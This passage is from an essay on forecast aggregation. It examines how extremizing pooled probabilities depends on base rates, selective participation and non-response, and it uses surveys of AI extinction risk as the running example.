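On the Metaculus questions, moving the pooled forecast away from 36%, the share of questions that resolved as "yes", worked better than moving it away from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their own method on data from which they could read the base rate directly. Of about a million home loans, 8.5% had defaulted, and of about 73,000 used cars, around 12% were defective.

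No such record exists for AI catastrophe, and the choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. If researchers in the four-group example would have said 50% before seeing any evidence, extremizing by a factor of 1.5 lowers their pooled estimate from 5.8% to 1.5%. If they would have said 1%, the same factor raises it to 13%, because the evidence has made them more worried. People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about this starting point, so extremizing can't settle their disagreement.

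### When silence should count

The case for extremizing assumes that the forecasts in the pool are a fair sample of the evidence. This assumption fails if only people with strong evidence answer, as in Osborne and colleagues' model of costly reporting.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and 100 people look into it independently. If it is dangerous, each has a 9% chance of finding an alarming result, and if it is safe, each has a 1% chance. Anyone who finds one puts the chance of danger at 90%. Anyone who finds nothing alarming puts it at 48%, close to the 50% they started with, and stays silent.

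If three people report, their average is 90%. Extremizing with a factor of 1.5 raises it to 96%, and treating the three results as independent evidence raises it to 99.9%. But about nine reports would be expected if the technology were dangerous, and about one if it were safe. Counting the other 97 people's failure to find anything, the odds of danger are

9³ × (91/99)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.21

which is a probability of 17%. Each silent person provides very little evidence, but together they outweigh the three alarming results. With a fourth report, the probability would be 67%. The average of the reports would be 90% in either case, so an organiser who looked only at the average would miss the most important fact, which is how many people reported.

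Extremizing works here when everyone answers. The logarithmic pool of all 100 answers is 49.6%, just below the starting point. Multiplying its log-odds by 100, the right factor for 100 independent results, gives 17% again. Extremizing only the reported answers moves the estimate further from the right answer, because those answers are already unusually extreme.

Few organisers can account for non-participants in this way. Metaculus and prediction markets have no invitation list, and most of the people invited to the AI Impacts survey never opened the questionnaire. Assuming that they all had reassuring evidence would be as serious a mistake as ignoring them.

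### When extremizing still helps

Low participation doesn't cause this harm if people are absent for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose 100 forecasters start at 50%, and only five answer because the rest are on holiday. Each of the five has an independent piece of evidence that raised their estimate to 70%. Their combined evidence justifies a probability of 98.6%. The average is 70%, and extremizing with a factor of 1.5 raises it to 78%, which is clearly better but still far too low.

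The result is the same if the other 95 stayed silent because they had no evidence, provided that people are equally likely to lack evidence whether or not the event will happen. If those 95 had all answered 50%, the logarithmic pool of all 100 forecasts would have been 51%. The five volunteers are less representative of the group's opinions, but their pool is a better forecast. Selective participation can therefore improve accuracy when the people who take part are the ones with evidence.

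Which of these cases is closer to AI forecasting depends on how much evidence the participants share. Researchers in different specialities may know different things about what current systems can do, but they also read many of the same papers, follow the same benchmark results and have heard the same arguments for and against catastrophe. Selection probably adds to the overlap, since people who join a survey or panel through the same community are more likely to have learned from one another. If so, an extremizing factor that suited the whole field would be too high for the people who answered.

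### From elections to extinction

An extremizing factor fitted to questions about elections or wars can also fail on AI catastrophe, whichever formula is used, because it helps only if the new forecasts err in the same way as the old ones. Some factor other than 1 will almost always improve past forecasts, unless they were perfectly calibrated (events given a 20% chance happened 20% of the time, and so on), but the same factor may not improve future ones.

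The right extremizing factor can change even on one platform. In the forum debate, one contributor pointed out that Metaculus forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards. A factor fitted to the early questions would have been too high for the later ones.

Forecasts of catastrophe differ from short-range geopolitical forecasts in more ways than those two periods differed from each other. They concern an unprecedented event, sometimes decades away, and forecasters can't learn from feedback on earlier attempts. These forecasts could easily be overconfident. If so, the right extremizing factor would be below 1 and would move the estimate back towards the starting point.

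Checking the extremizing factor requires many comparable questions. Among 100 unrelated events, each with a pooled probability of 5.8%, about six should happen if that probability is right, and one or two if the probability extremized by a factor of 1.5 is right. Organisers could distinguish the two fairly well with a few hundred questions. They can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

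The choice of extremizing factor matters most for the smallest probabilities. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A factor of 1.5 reduces these to 0.54% and 0.02%, widening the gap from roughly eightfold to 23-fold. A policymaker who saw only the extremized figures might conclude that the superforecasters had nearly ruled out extinction from AI, even though much of that apparent certainty came from a factor chosen for other questions.

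### The same answers from different populations

No pooling rule can recover the views of people who didn't respond, because it uses only the answers received. The 110 respondents in the four-group example could have come from the 1,000 researchers described, whose linear pool is 12.3%. They could also have come from a different 1,000 researchers with an 11% response rate in every group and a linear pool of 14.2%. The organiser would receive the same answers from both populations, so any rule would give the same figure for both, and that figure would be wrong for at least one of them.

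Neyman and Roughgarden use this kind of argument to prove limits on what any rule can achieve, constructing pairs of situations that produce identical forecasts but require different conclusions. More sophisticated formulas don't help, because the organiser can't observe which situation produced the forecasts.

If the organiser knew each group's reply rate, inverse-probability weighting would return the linear pool to 12.3% and the logarithmic pool to 5.8%. The two figures would still differ because the rules summarise the same opinions differently, but neither would be biased by who replied.
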